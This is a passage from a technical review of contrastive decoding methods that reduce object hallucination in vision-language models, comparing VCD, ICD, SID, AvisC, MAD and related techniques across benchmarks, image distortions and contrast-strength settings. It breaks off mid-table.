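The term "uncertainty noise" is also slightly misleading, because VCD makes the final probabilities less spread out. *NoLan* (2026) reports their entropy, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, VCD reduced entropy from 0.65 to 0.46 on POPE and from 2.99 to 0.86 on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. This fits the formula, which doubles the clean lead before subtracting, and the cut-off removes further alternatives. A high final probability is therefore not evidence that the subtraction left a correct answer intact.

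### Counting broken and repaired answers

Most benchmarks report only the final score, in which repaired and broken answers cancel out. Chen, Li and colleagues designed CONCOR to count them separately. It uses 2,000 MSCOCO pictures, each with a multiple-choice question that asks which of five objects is visible. One is present. The four absent ones are:

- the object that most often accompanies some object in the picture,
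- the one that best fits the scene as a whole,
- one that hardly ever occurs in such scenes,
- one chosen at random from the rest.

For a picture with a backpack, a book, a mobile phone and a knife, the right answer was "backpack" and the wrong ones were "person", "dining table", "zebra" and "sink". About 90 per cent of the MSCOCO pictures with a backpack also show a person, so "person" is a likely mistake.

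Models often prefer certain letters, so each question appears in five orders, with every object once at each letter from A to E. An answer counts as correct if the model gets at least three of the five orders right. Chen, Li and colleagues read the logits of both passes at the position of the answer letter, before any cut-off, so earlier text can't influence the comparison. From these they compute a grounding margin, which is the bracket in the success condition averaged over the absent objects:

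grounding margin = adjustment of the present object − mean adjustment of the absent objects

A positive margin means that the subtraction favours the present object. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with sampling and alpha = 1:

| Method | Mean margin | Questions with a positive margin | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
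| Ordinary decoding | – | – | – | – | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 100 | 62 | 69.2% |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 8 | 135 | 77.5% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 81 | 288 | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 15 | 255 | 83.1% |

The differences in accuracy come from answers that flip between right and wrong. Ordinary decoding answers 1,422 of 2,000 questions correctly, or 71.1 per cent. VCD gets 100 of these wrong and corrects 62 others, which leaves 1,384 correct answers, or 69.2 per cent. SID gets 81 wrong and corrects 288, which brings the total to 1,629, or 81.5 per cent. The same calculation gives 1,549 correct answers for ICD and 1,662 for AvisC.

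SID and AvisC have similar accuracies, but SID turns about one in eighteen correct answers into wrong ones, while AvisC does this to about one in ninety-five. In the answers SID broke, its weakened run had scored the object that was present 0.76 points higher than the clean run did, and the wrong answer that replaced it 1.52 points lower. Subtracting the weakened run therefore cut the right answer's lead by 2.28 points. ICD broke only 8 answers, which might matter more than SID's higher accuracy in an application where introducing an error is worse than leaving one uncorrected. A larger alpha magnifies these tendencies, and at alpha = 3 VCD and SID lost accuracy while ICD and AvisC gained.

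AvisC also shows why it makes no sense to ask whether a method "suppresses" hallucinated objects. In the answers it corrected, it raised the scores of the wrong objects too, but by less than the score of the object that was present. The present object gained 17.44 points, its strongest competitor 16.16 and the others 14.49.

These accuracies come from sampling, which may overstate the gains of the successful methods. On some of the "repaired" questions, the correct letter may already have been the most probable, and the random draw missed it. Greedy decoding would have answered those correctly without a second pass. The margins don't depend on the draw, but a positive margin on such a question only adds to the correct letter's existing lead. VCD's accuracy fell even though the baseline was weak, so this caveat doesn't excuse its result.

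VCD's poor result is also fairly stable. Chen, Li and colleagues changed the choice of wrong answers, simulated missing labels, and repeated the test on two other image datasets, Open Images and Objects365. Its mean margin stayed close to zero throughout and was always below those of the other three methods.

### The same method on another model

A method that works on one model may do harm on another. Chen, Li and colleagues ran the same questions on larger and differently built models, with these accuracies in per cent:

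| Model | Ordinary decoding | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 71.1 | 69.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 47.2 | 41.2 | 41.7 | 50.1 | 71.3 |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 21.8 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 31.6 | 39.8 |

ICD's results vary most between models. It favoured the present object on 93.6 per cent of questions with the smaller LLaVA-1.5, but on only 5.6 per cent with the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, whose accuracy fell from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues, who proposed ICD, had seen larger gains on InstructBLIP than on LLaVA-1.5. The cause is unclear. InstructBLIP seems to handle this kind of question badly even without ICD, although random guessing would score only about 6 per cent under the three-out-of-five rule.

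The reversal also depends on the answer format. In a smaller test with 200 pictures, the model could name several objects, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one and every object it named was in the picture. In this test, ICD raised the same InstructBLIP model's accuracy from 52.5 to 55.0 per cent, a difference of five pictures. It lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP in both formats.

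VCD reduced accuracy on all four models, even on the larger LLaVA-1.5, where its mean margin was positive (0.178). A positive mean can hide losses because it averages over four absent objects, while the answer usually depends on the strongest of them. It can also hide a minority of questions with large negative margins.

### Captions and the text that comes before an object

In a caption, the subtraction acts on every word, and each choice affects the words that follow. A method can therefore do well when the model names an object and still produce worse captions. AvisC had the best accuracy on CONCOR with the smaller LLaVA-1.5, but on AMBER, a benchmark that includes free descriptions, it raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 46.4 to 48.0 per cent. VCD left the share unchanged, while ICD lowered it to 40.2 per cent and SID to 39.0 per cent.

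To find the reason, Chen, Li and colleagues used ordinary decoding to continue descriptions from its own openings and from openings generated by each method. The hallucination rate of the continuations was 21.3 per cent after ordinary openings, about 22.5 after openings from VCD, ICD or SID, and 23.3 after those from AvisC. The increases are small, but they come from the openings alone, since all the continuations used ordinary decoding.

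One possible reason is that contrastive decoding makes the text more descriptive. With sampling, all five methods tested produced more adjectives, adverbs, numbers and expressions of place per 100 words than ordinary decoding did. To test whether such words lead to hallucinations, the researchers took 120 descriptions whose first sentence contained no hallucinated objects and added either neutral filler or filler full of colours and adjectives that named no new objects. After the descriptive filler, the share of continuations with a hallucinated object rose from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent.

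The share of object mentions that were wrong hardly changed, at 23.7 and 24.1 per cent. The model named more objects, 195 instead of 135, and so had more chances to be wrong. The filler was much denser than anything a decoding method adds, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to those methods. But the experiment shows that words other than object names can cause later hallucinations.

*First Logit Boosting* (2026) found that under VCD, ICD and M3ID, the scores of present objects fell as captions grew longer, while those of absent objects rose. A plausible explanation is that both passes contain the same caption text, so their predictions become more alike as that text grows and has more influence on the next word. The subtraction would then be less able to separate words supported by the picture from words suggested by the text.

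### General ability and fluency

People who use one of these methods to reduce hallucinations will usually apply it to every question, including those about charts, sums or written text. In tests with greedy decoding by Huo and colleagues, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 1,510.8 to 1,488.5 on MME, which consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, and from 64.4 to 63.8 on MMBench, which consists mostly of multiple-choice questions on twenty abilities. ICD lowered the scores further, to 1,473.2 and 63.0. VCD also lowered scores by 0.8 points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, and by 1.6 on the college-level questions of MMMU.

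Noise is probably a poor distortion for tasks such as reading a number in a chart. Light noise may leave the number readable, so the subtraction lowers the right answer's score. With heavy noise, the subtraction may lower the scores of all digits equally, which doesn't help the model choose between them.

Yin and colleagues measured larger losses under greedy decoding. VCD reduced the MME perception score from 1,475.1 to 1,389.9 and the cognition score from 349.6 to 294.6. It also lowered the score on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, from 83.8 to 81.2. SID did nearly as badly on MME, with 1,396.4 for perception and 304.1 for cognition. Huo and colleagues, who developed SID, found instead that it raised the MME score slightly, to 1,520.4. The two groups thus disagree about SID, but both found that VCD lowered MME scores.

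The two papers disagree on whether VCD reduces hallucination in captions. Yin and colleagues found that it raised CHAIR_s from 21.6 to 25.4. Huo and colleagues found that it lowered CHAIR_s from 49.6 to 46.8 with LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.6 to 44.0 with InstructBLIP. Huo and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per caption, and Yin and colleagues' much lower baseline suggests that their captions were shorter. VCD may help more when a model writes at length, but comparing two papers can't establish that.

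Contrastive decoding can also make the output ungrammatical. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Logits* that the distorted pass still follows grammar and gives high scores to words such as "the" and "of". They argue that the subtraction penalises these words although they are needed. The penalty is relative, because a word with the same score in both passes keeps that score, while words that score higher in the clean pass than in the distorted one gain. After "The dog is lying on", suppose "the" has a logit of 6.0 in both passes, while "lawn" has 5.0 in the clean pass and 3.0 in the distorted one. The subtraction raises "lawn" to 7.0, above "the", and the sentence loses its article. The cut-off prevents this only when the clean pass makes the article nearly certain.

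Chen, Sun and colleagues found that VCD's captions scored lower than ordinary ones on CIDEr, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BLEU, four measures of agreement with captions written by people. A well-written caption can lose points on these measures for being more ornate, so the lower scores are weak evidence of damaged grammar. But GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated the captions lower, and Huo and colleagues had already noticed that VCD produced less fluent text. Both groups were promoting alternatives to VCD.

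### Why other papers report gains

Many papers report that VCD improves scores on these same benchmarks. Wan and colleagues, for example, found that it raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 562.5 to 580.6 on four MME subsets and from 26.1 to 30.9 on MM-Vet, a test of combined abilities. They compared VCD with ordinary sampling, while the losses above are relative to greedy decoding.

The choice of baseline matters because sampling sometimes draws a wrong answer to which the model gave a low probability. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether there was a mobile phone in a picture without one, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent. Sampling gets this question wrong about one time in eleven, while greedy decoding always gets it right. VCD with sampling makes such errors rarer because it concentrates the probabilities and cuts off unlikely tokens. It can therefore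 score higher without correcting any case in which the model gave the wrong answer the highest probability.

Two of the studies measured LLaVA-1.5 both ways, so their figures allow a direct comparison. Higher is better except for CHAIR_s.

| Test | Sampling | Sampling with VCD | Greedy | Greedy with VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE random (Huo and colleagues) | 84.9 | 87.7 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| POPE adversarial (Huo and colleagues) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
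| Four MME subsets (Huo and colleagues) | 556.1 | 571.5 | 594.1 | 586.9 |
| MME perception (Yin and colleagues) | 1,282.1 | 1,361.7 | 1,475.1 | 1,389.9 |
| CHAIR_s (Huo and colleagues) | 51.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| CHAIR_s (Yin and colleagues) | 23.2 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |

On the four MME subsets, VCD gains 15.4 points over sampling but loses 7.2 against greedy decoding. Greedy decoding alone beats both versions of VCD on these subsets, on the perception part of MME, and on POPE's random set. The MM-Vet gain also fits this pattern. Wan and colleagues reached 30.9 with VCD and sampling, while Huo and colleagues measured 31.1 with greedy decoding alone and 30.2 after adding VCD.

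The choice of baseline doesn't explain all of VCD's gains. Huo and colleagues found that VCD also improved on greedy decoding on POPE's adversarial set and on long captions, though Yin and colleagues found losses on both kinds of task. Sampling is also a realistic baseline, since most multimodal models use it by default to vary their replies. An operator who needs that variety may see a real improvement over the current settings. For short factual answers, where variety has no value, greedy decoding is worth trying first, since it takes only one pass per token.

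## Choosing a distortion for the task and the model

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared VCD's Gaussian noise with three other image distortions. Noise did not come first in any of the twelve tests, and the best distortion varied with the model and the benchmark. On one model, a badly matched distortion gave lower scores than ordinary decoding. Users of contrastive decoding therefore have to choose a distortion, and the default Gaussian noise is a weak choice.

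### What to remove and what to keep

A good distortion removes the evidence for the right answer and leaves the tempting wrong answer as likely as before. A simple model makes this precise. Split the right answer's clean lead over the wrong one into s, the part that comes from the picture, and b, the part that comes from learned habits. When habit favours the wrong answer, b is negative. Suppose the distortion leaves a share k of the visual part and changes the habitual part from b to b′. With alpha = 1, the final lead is twice the clean lead minus the distorted lead:

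final lead = 2(s + b) − (ks + b′)

Take s = 1.0 and b = −1.4, so that ordinary greedy decoding gives the wrong answer by 0.4 points. Three distortions then lead to different results:

| Effect of the distortion | k | b′ | Final lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the evidence, keeps the habit | 0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Leaves most of the evidence | 0.8 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Removes the evidence and the habit | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

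Only the distortion that removes the evidence and keeps the habit corrects the answer. Real logits do not divide so neatly, but this simplified model shows why a distortion can be too weak or too destructive. No distortion can fix the answer if the multimodal model has misread the picture, because s is then negative and removing the visual part makes the error worse.

Huo and colleagues similarly say that the weakened run should ideally favour objects that usually accompany the right one while suppressing the right one. The contrast worked less well when they removed every image token after the language model's first layer than when they kept a few. They argue that a run without any visual context hallucinates aimlessly, so its errors no longer resemble the ones that need correcting.

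### Four image distortions compared

Lee and colleagues tested noise, image removal, downsampling and editing on InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. They used POPE's three question sets and MME, all with yes-or-no answers. The table shows percentage accuracy and omits POPE's popular set, where editing was best for InstructBLIP and downsampling tied with removal for the other two models.

| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | Noise | No image | Downsampling | Editing |
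|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, POPE random | 82.5 | 85.8 | **88.0** | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| InstructBLIP, POPE adversarial | 75.2 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 80.1 | **82.9** |
| InstructBLIP, MME | 68.8 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 | **74.7** |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE random | 83.2 | 86.3 | 87.1 | **87.9** | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE adversarial | 78.8 | 80.5 | **82.7** | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MME | 70.5 | 73.3 | 73.2 | **76.5** | 74.8 |
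| Qwen-VL, POPE random | 84.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 | **87.5** | 84.5 |
| Qwen-VL, POPE adversarial | 82.2 | 83.2 | 83.7 | **84.2** | 82.4 |
| Qwen-VL, MME | 72.0 | 74.7 | 73.3 | **76.4** | 76.3 |

The ordinary POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL are within 0.2 points of the scores Leng and colleagues measured with sampling, so this table very probably uses sampling too. If so, part of every gain may come from the plausibility cut-off, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.2. All four distortions share that cut-off, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing them with ordinary decoding.

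**Gaussian noise** obscures small details first and eventually the whole picture. Its main weakness is that the noisy run often gives nearly the same answer as the clean one. Lee and colleagues found only a small distance between the two runs' probabilities on both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. In the simple model, this means k stays close to 1.

Adding more noise does not reliably help. Leng and colleagues varied the number of noise steps for LLaVA-1.5 on MME's existence, count, position and colour subsets. VCD scored 586.7 with 200 steps, 591.7 with 500, 578.9 with 700 and 557.8 with 999. Ordinary decoding scored 565.3 in their main test, so 999 steps, their setting for POPE, seems not to help here. On MME's whole perception section, however, 999 steps gave the highest score of the four step counts. The scores at 500 steps on the four subsets varied by 36 points between runs, too much to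 conclude that 500 is best. Lee and colleagues found that stronger distortion generally gave better results, which agrees with the perception scores but not with those on the four subsets.

**Removing the image** leaves only the question and the text so far. This isolates language habits, and it gave LLaVA-1.5 its best score on the adversarial questions. But many hallucinations start from something in the picture. A dining table suggests a fork, for example, and a run without the image misses that association unless the text already mentions a table. The model can also stop answering the question, as InstructBLIP did when it mostly replied with something other than yes or no. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL still gave valid answers without an image, but removal was the least effective distortion for both on MME.

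**Downsampling** shrinks each side of the picture to 1/32 of its length, then enlarges the result back to full size. This takes very little computation. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 20 by 15 blocks of colour. Small objects and lettering disappear, but a beach still looks roughly like a beach, so the model probably still expects the things that usually appear on one. That may be why downsampling had the highest overall accuracy, 82.4 per cent, against 82.1 for removal, 81.4 for editing and 81.0 for noise. It should fail when the answer depends on something large or on broad areas of colour, because these remain visible.

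**Editing** instead adds the suspected error to the picture. For the question "Is there a car in the image?", an image-editing model called InstructPix2Pix gets the instruction "a car". If the original picture has no car, the edit adds one, the weakened run outputs yes, and the subtraction pushes the answer towards no. If the picture already has a car, the edit changes little and the subtraction barely changes the answer.

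This makes editing good at removing false yeses but poor at recovering objects that the model overlooks. The sampling tests by Leng and colleagues fit this pattern. On POPE's random set, LLaVA-1.5 found only 73 per cent of the objects present, but 92 per cent of its yes answers were right. It had few false yeses to remove, and editing did not raise its accuracy there. InstructBLIP gave more false yeses, and editing helped it most. Qwen-VL is even more cautious than LLaVA-1.5, and editing lowered its accuracy on the popular set from 85.1 to 83.8 per cent.

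Editing also needs a question that names what to add, which "Describe this photograph" does not. Some MME questions name things that are hard to draw, such as a total of two trains or a particular word in a logo. For the reasoning questions, Lee and colleagues passed the whole question to the editor. When the edit fails, the two runs agree and the second pass is wasted.

### Filtering frequencies and masking objects

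Downsampling is a crude form of frequency filtering. A picture's low frequencies are its gradual changes, such as broad areas of light and colour, and its high frequencies are edges, texture and print. A low-pass filter keeps the gradual changes and blurs the rest, so the downsampling results are a reasonable guide to it. A high-pass filter keeps the outlines and discards the broad areas. It should suit questions about colour or brightness, but it will often leave an object recognisable by its outline. Lee and colleagues did not test high-pass filtering, so their ranking should not be extended to it.

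Masking the most prominent object removes the evidence for it more directly. If a program hides a dog on a lawn, the image no longer supports "dog", but the lawn still suggests "frisbee". Leng and colleagues themselves proposed blurring individual objects as an improvement on noise. However, the program must first find the object. This usually requires a separate detector, which can miss the small or half-hidden objects that models also get wrong.

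Masking has a further problem with yes-or-no questions. If someone asks about a fork that is not in the picture, the program has no fork to mask. If it masks nothing, both runs use the same picture and the subtraction cannot correct a false yes. If it masks the table instead, it might remove the context that suggested the fork. Masking is therefore a more natural choice for captions, where a present object competes with an absent one for the next word.

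SID has nearly the same effect as masking the object in question, but it doesn't need a detector. Huo and colleagues displayed the image tokens it keeps and found that most lie away from that object. When the question was about a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens showed the background, and when it was about a couch behind the cup, they showed other parts of the scene. SID selects tokens using the model's own attention at each step, so the selection changes as a caption moves from one object to the next.

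Distortions of image tokens also seem to transfer better between models. In the CONCOR test, Chen and colleagues counted how often each method favoured the present object over the absent ones. Across four models, AvisC did so on 92 to 99 per cent of questions, SID on 75 to 97 per cent and VCD on 34 to 61 per cent. ICD, as described above, reversed direction on the larger InstructBLIP. The test used multiple-choice questions about objects, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods perform on charts or written text.

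### The same distortion for presence, colour, count and position

Suppose a photograph shows a green fire hydrant to the left of a bench. After heavy downsampling, the hydrant is a few green blocks that could as well be a bush. For the question "Is there a fire hydrant?", the distortion has removed the evidence for "yes". Now take the question "What colour is the fire hydrant?" The question already supplies the hydrant, and the blocks are still green. In text, hydrants are usually red, so the scores might be these:

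| Run | Logit of "green" | Logit of "red" | Final "green" | Final "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 4.3 | – | – |
| Downsampled | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Greyscale | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Downsampling lowers both scores by 0.1, and "red" stays ahead by 0.3. Turning the picture grey removes the evidence for "green" but hardly affects the model's bias towards calling hydrants red, so the subtraction corrects the answer. Downsampling is the better choice for the presence question, because a grey hydrant still looks like a hydrant.

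Questions about position need another distortion. Downsampling and greyscale both leave the green blocks to the left of the bench. Mirroring the picture moves them to the right, which reverses the visual evidence instead of removing it. In the simple model, this means k = −1, and the final lead becomes 3s + b if the habit stays the same. If the picture favours "left" by 0.5 and habit favours "right" by 0.8, ordinary decoding answers "right". Removing the picture would put "left" ahead by 0.2, and mirroring it would put "left" ahead by 0.7. Mirroring would not help with the colour question, and it would not change the number of hydrants. A counting question needs a distortion that hides some of the hydrants or merges them into one shape.

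The effect of noise is uneven across these four kinds of question, which MME scores separately. Each kind is scored out of 200 points, and the table gives the change in score when VCD replaces ordinary decoding.

| Model, decoding and source | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, sampling (Leng and colleagues) | +9.0 | +13.7 | +14.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen-VL, sampling (Leng and colleagues) | +1.0 | +3.3 | −3.7 | +8.7 |
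| InstructBLIP, sampling (Leng and colleagues) | +27.3 | +17.0 | −2.7 | +25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, sampling (Huo and colleagues) | +2.7 | +3.3 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy (Huo and colleagues) | −2.8 | −2.2 | −3.0 | −0.2 |

No kind of question gained consistently. Position scores fell on two of the three models even with sampling, and LLaVA-1.5 lost points on all four kinds with greedy decoding. Colour scores hardly changed on LLaVA-1.5 but rose by 26 points on InstructBLIP, so the effect of a distortion can't be predicted from the picture alone. Count scores varied by up to 20 points between runs, and the smaller differences may be chance.

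### How a weakened run passes on its bias

Runs on distorted inputs are also biased towards certain answers regardless of the question. Lee and colleagues found that, with distorted images, InstructBLIP tended to answer yes on POPE and LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer no. Subtracting a distorted run pushes every final answer away from that run's bias, so towards no for InstructBLIP and towards yes for LLaVA-1.5.

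The POPE results of Leng and colleagues show this pattern. On the random set, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's recall from 72.8 to 83.3 per cent and hardly changed its precision. With InstructBLIP, it raised precision from 81.7 to 88.6 per cent and hardly changed recall. In both cases, the shift happened to counteract the model's weakness. A distortion with the opposite bias might have made that weakness worse, even if it hid the same parts of the picture.

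Lee and colleagues propose using entropy to choose a distortion, expecting a less certain weakened run to work better for subtraction. This is doubtful for greedy decoding. On a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is greatest when "yes" and "no" score equally. Subtracting such a run only doubles the existing lead, so sampling picks the lower-scoring answer less often but the greedy answer doesn't change. The rule may therefore work in their tests for reasons largely unrelated to hallucination. Editing is also an exception. It worked best for InstructBLIP on two of the three sets, even though the edited picture gives a very confident wrong answer on POPE.

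### Misleading instructions

A distorted instruction has to suit the task, just as a distorted picture does. One of the two negative prompts that Huo and colleagues cite, about a confused object detector, is meant to make the model less accurate about what is in the picture. It has no obvious bearing on arithmetic or on a paragraph of text.

The prompt that tells the model to answer with the opposite of what the user asks would not correct any yes-or-no answers if the model obeyed it perfectly. The distorted run would reverse the whole clean lead, including the part that comes from habit, so the final lead would be 2(s + b) + (s + b), or three times the clean lead. The model would become more certain of every answer without changing any of them. The instruction helps only to the extent that the model obeys it imperfectly, in a way that happens to preserve the habit.

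In open-ended description, the refusals that Huo and colleagues observed contain no invented objects to subtract. These refusals matter less during decoding than when the distorted run generates text alone, because ICD makes both runs continue the same text. Once the clean run has begun "The picture shows a", the distorted run has to score the next word of that sentence. Its scores may still be odd, because the model is continuing an answer where it would otherwise have refused.

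The caption results suggest that some useful signal remains. With greedy decoding, ICD lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49.6 to 47.4 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.6 to 46.3 per cent on InstructBLIP. It brought no improvement on Shikra, a model of similar size (47.1 and 47.3 per cent).

The larger gain on InstructBLIP may come from where the prompt goes. In InstructBLIP, the prompt passes through the Q-Former and changes the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, it goes straight to the language model, next to the same image tokens as in the clean run, so all the visual evidence remains available. The same prompt therefore distorts the image in InstructBLIP but only the text in LLaVA-1.5. A developer who moves ICD to a new model needs to check which case applies and then test it, because ICD failed on multiple-choice questions with InstructBLIP even though the prompt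 reached the Q-Former.

### Order, frames and sound

A video shows the order of events, which no single picture contains. Suppose a clip shows a man opening a door and then sitting down, and the question is which he did first. Light noise on every frame leaves both actions visible in the right order. Heavy noise hides both actions, along with the evidence that there is a door or a chair. Shuffling the frames removes the order but keeps the actions, which neither level of noise does. Playing the frames backwards reverses the order, as a mirror reverses left and right.

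Dropping frames, as TCD does, lies in between. A brief event can vanish if it falls in the missing frames, but a slow one remains visible in the other frames, still in the right order. SEASON, which the timing tests above included, uses two distortions. It contrasts the clip with one version that damages the information about time and another that damages what the individual frames show, and it adjusts the weight of the two for each token. This covers more kinds of error but requires a third run.

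Xiao and Zhou make the more general objection that noise and frame dropping don't depend on the question. In a long clip, most frames and objects are irrelevant to the question, so random distortion will often miss the relevant part. Their method, MACD, instead masks particular objects and frames and uses the model to find out which ones matter.

Sound brings a different problem, because evidence in one channel can cause an error about the other. *MAD* gives the example of a clip in which a hammer is visible but not audible. When asked whether the hammer makes a sound, the model answers "yes" because of what the video shows. If the distortion damages the video, the score of "yes" falls. The subtraction favors answers whose scores fall under distortion, so it raises "yes" further and strengthens the influence of the irrelevant channel.

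An extended version of VCD subtracts the model's outputs from three extra runs, one with damaged video, one with damaged sound and one with both. On AVHBench, a benchmark for errors in which sound or video misleads the model about the other, this method lowered the accuracy of VideoLLaMA2-AV from 77.4 to 70.4 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-Omni from 76.9 to 73.7 per cent. The largest loss, from 75.7 to 66.0 per cent, was for VideoLLaMA2-AV on questions about sounds that the video wrongly suggests.

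MAD uses the same four runs but first asks the model, "To answer this question, which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" It reads the logits of the three possible replies and converts them into weights that sum to 1. Each weight then sets the strength of the corresponding contrast. For "What kind of music is playing in the background?", the weights were 0.59 for audio, 0.16 for video and 0.25 for both. With the paper's base strength of 2.5, collecting the terms of its formula gives

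final logit = 3.25 × clean + 1.85 × video damaged + 0.78 × sound damaged − 1.88 × both damaged

The run with damaged video now has a large positive weight. On a question about sound, MAD therefore subtracts bad runs and also adds the output of this run, in which the picture cannot mislead the model.

This raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy to 79.4 per cent on AVHBench and from 73.5 to 81.3 per cent on a second benchmark, CMM. Most of the CMM gain does not depend on the model's judgement of the question, because the same formula with three equal weights reached 79.4 per cent on CMM. The tailored weights added the remaining 1.9 points. Rewording the query about modalities changed the results by less than one point, so at least the query's wording needs little design.

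### Letting a program choose

Several methods try to make these decisions for the developer. Most need a ready-made list of distortions, and they differ in how they choose from it.

VACoDe, which Kim, Cho and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries several alterations of the picture for each question and keeps the one whose output probabilities differ most from those of the clean run. It needs no training, and it can pick a colour change for one question and a crop for the next. However, it needs a trial run for every alteration before it can start generating the answer. The selection rule is also questionable, because a large difference may mean that the distortion has destroyed the model's habits as well as the visual evidence. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, editing changed LLaVA-1.5's POPE probabilities more than noise or downsampling did, yet it did not improve results on the random set.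 VACoDe removes the need to choose a distortion for each task, but someone still has to compile a list that contains a suitable one.

Octopus, by Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), trains a small additional network to pick a contrastive strategy at each step of the answer, since one word in a caption may go wrong because of language habits and another because the model attends to the wrong part of the picture. But contrastive decoding then requires training, with examples that show which strategy helped, and the network's choices are not guaranteed to carry over to another model or kind of question. Switching strategies also adds computation, because a branch that was idle has to process the text so far before it can supply scores. Instead of choosing a distortion, the designer has to choose the strategies and the training data.

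Another approach is to use several weakened runs at once. Lee and colleagues combined all four of their distortions, weighting each contrastive adjustment by the entropy of the weakened run. (The minus sign before the adjustments in their printed formula would reverse the contrast and is presumably a misprint.) It was reasonable to expect a benefit, because the different distortions mostly corrected different answers on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

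| Weakened runs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Downsampling alone | 82.4% |
| No image and downsampling | 83.0% |
| No image, downsampling and editing | 83.2% |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 83.3% |
| All four, weighted equally | 83.0% |

The full combination gains 0.9 points over downsampling alone, but it needs five runs per token instead of two, plus an image-editing model. Two weakened runs give two thirds of the gain, and adding the noise run to the other three contributes only 0.1 points. Weighting the runs by their distance from the clean probabilities, a rule similar to the one in VACoDe, gave 82.9 per cent, slightly less than equal weights. Combining distortions makes a very bad choice less likely, but each distortion still needs its own settings, such as the step count or the degree of downsampling.

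CRoPS (2026) also combines several weakened runs, one of which lacks selected words of the text as well as parts of the image. The idea is that a half-finished caption already contains information from the image, so removing the image alone leaves some of the evidence in place. Removing words as well addresses this problem, which a better image distortion cannot fix, but it requires another run and a rule for deciding which words to remove.

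MACD tailors the distortion most closely, searching for a new one for each clip and question. After the detector finds the objects, MACD adjusts the strength of the object and frame masks to make the words of the question as hard as possible for the model to predict. Masks that increase the difficulty end at full strength, irrelevant ones drop to zero, and unchanged ones stay at their initial strength of 0.75.

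Xiao and Zhou use the question for this search because the right answer is unknown and the model's first answer may be a hallucination. That is sensible, but predicting a question is a different task from answering it. For "What is the beluga doing to the child?", hiding the whale surely makes the word "beluga" harder to predict, but the search may not find the few frames that show what the whale does. If the question names something that never appears in the clip, there is again nothing to mask.

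Xiao and Zhou report the largest benefits where objects are small, partly hidden or often seen together. Besides the computation described above, the search requires choosing a detector, the number of rounds and how far to move the masks in each round. An object the detector misses cannot get its own mask, however important it is.

For a service with one well-defined task, a small trial may be more useful than any of these methods. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to compare the leads in the clean and distorted runs for two or three distortions that take little compute. The most informative questions are those that greedy decoding gets wrong. With alpha = 1, the distortion suits the task if the distorted run more than doubles the wrong answer's lead on many of these questions and rarely does the same for right answers. A larger alpha needs a smaller increase, just over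 a third at alpha = 3, but it also turns right answers into wrong ones more easily. If the distorted run seldom increases the wrong answer's lead, changing alpha won't make the distortion useful.

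## Setting the contrast strength and the plausibility cut-off

Two numbers determine how far a distortion can change an answer. Alpha, the contrast strength, multiplies every contrastive adjustment. Beta, the plausibility cut-off, sets which tokens remain candidates. Many papers take alpha = 1 and beta = 0.1 from VCD. Both values need testing, because a larger alpha helps some methods and harms others, and when tokens are sampled, the cut-off alone produces much of the gain that papers attribute to the contrastive subtraction.

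### Contrast strength

Alpha changes the size of an adjustment but never its direction. When two answers compete and the adjustment favours the one that is behind, that answer takes over once

alpha > clean lead / (adjustment of the answer behind − adjustment of the leader)

Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 1.2 points and the adjustment favours the right one by 0.4 points per unit of alpha. The model changes its answer once alpha exceeds 3. On another question, the right answer leads by 0.9 and the adjustment favours the wrong one by 0.3 per unit, so this answer also changes once alpha exceeds 3. Raising alpha from 1 to 4 corrects the first answer but makes the second one wrong. A larger alpha therefore helps only if the adjustment usually favours the right answer.

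Chen and colleagues tested this by raising alpha from 1 to 3 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on CONCOR, their set of multiple-choice questions about visible objects. Ordinary decoding scored 71.1 per cent.

| Method | Questions where the adjustment favours the present object | Accuracy, alpha = 1 | Accuracy, alpha = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
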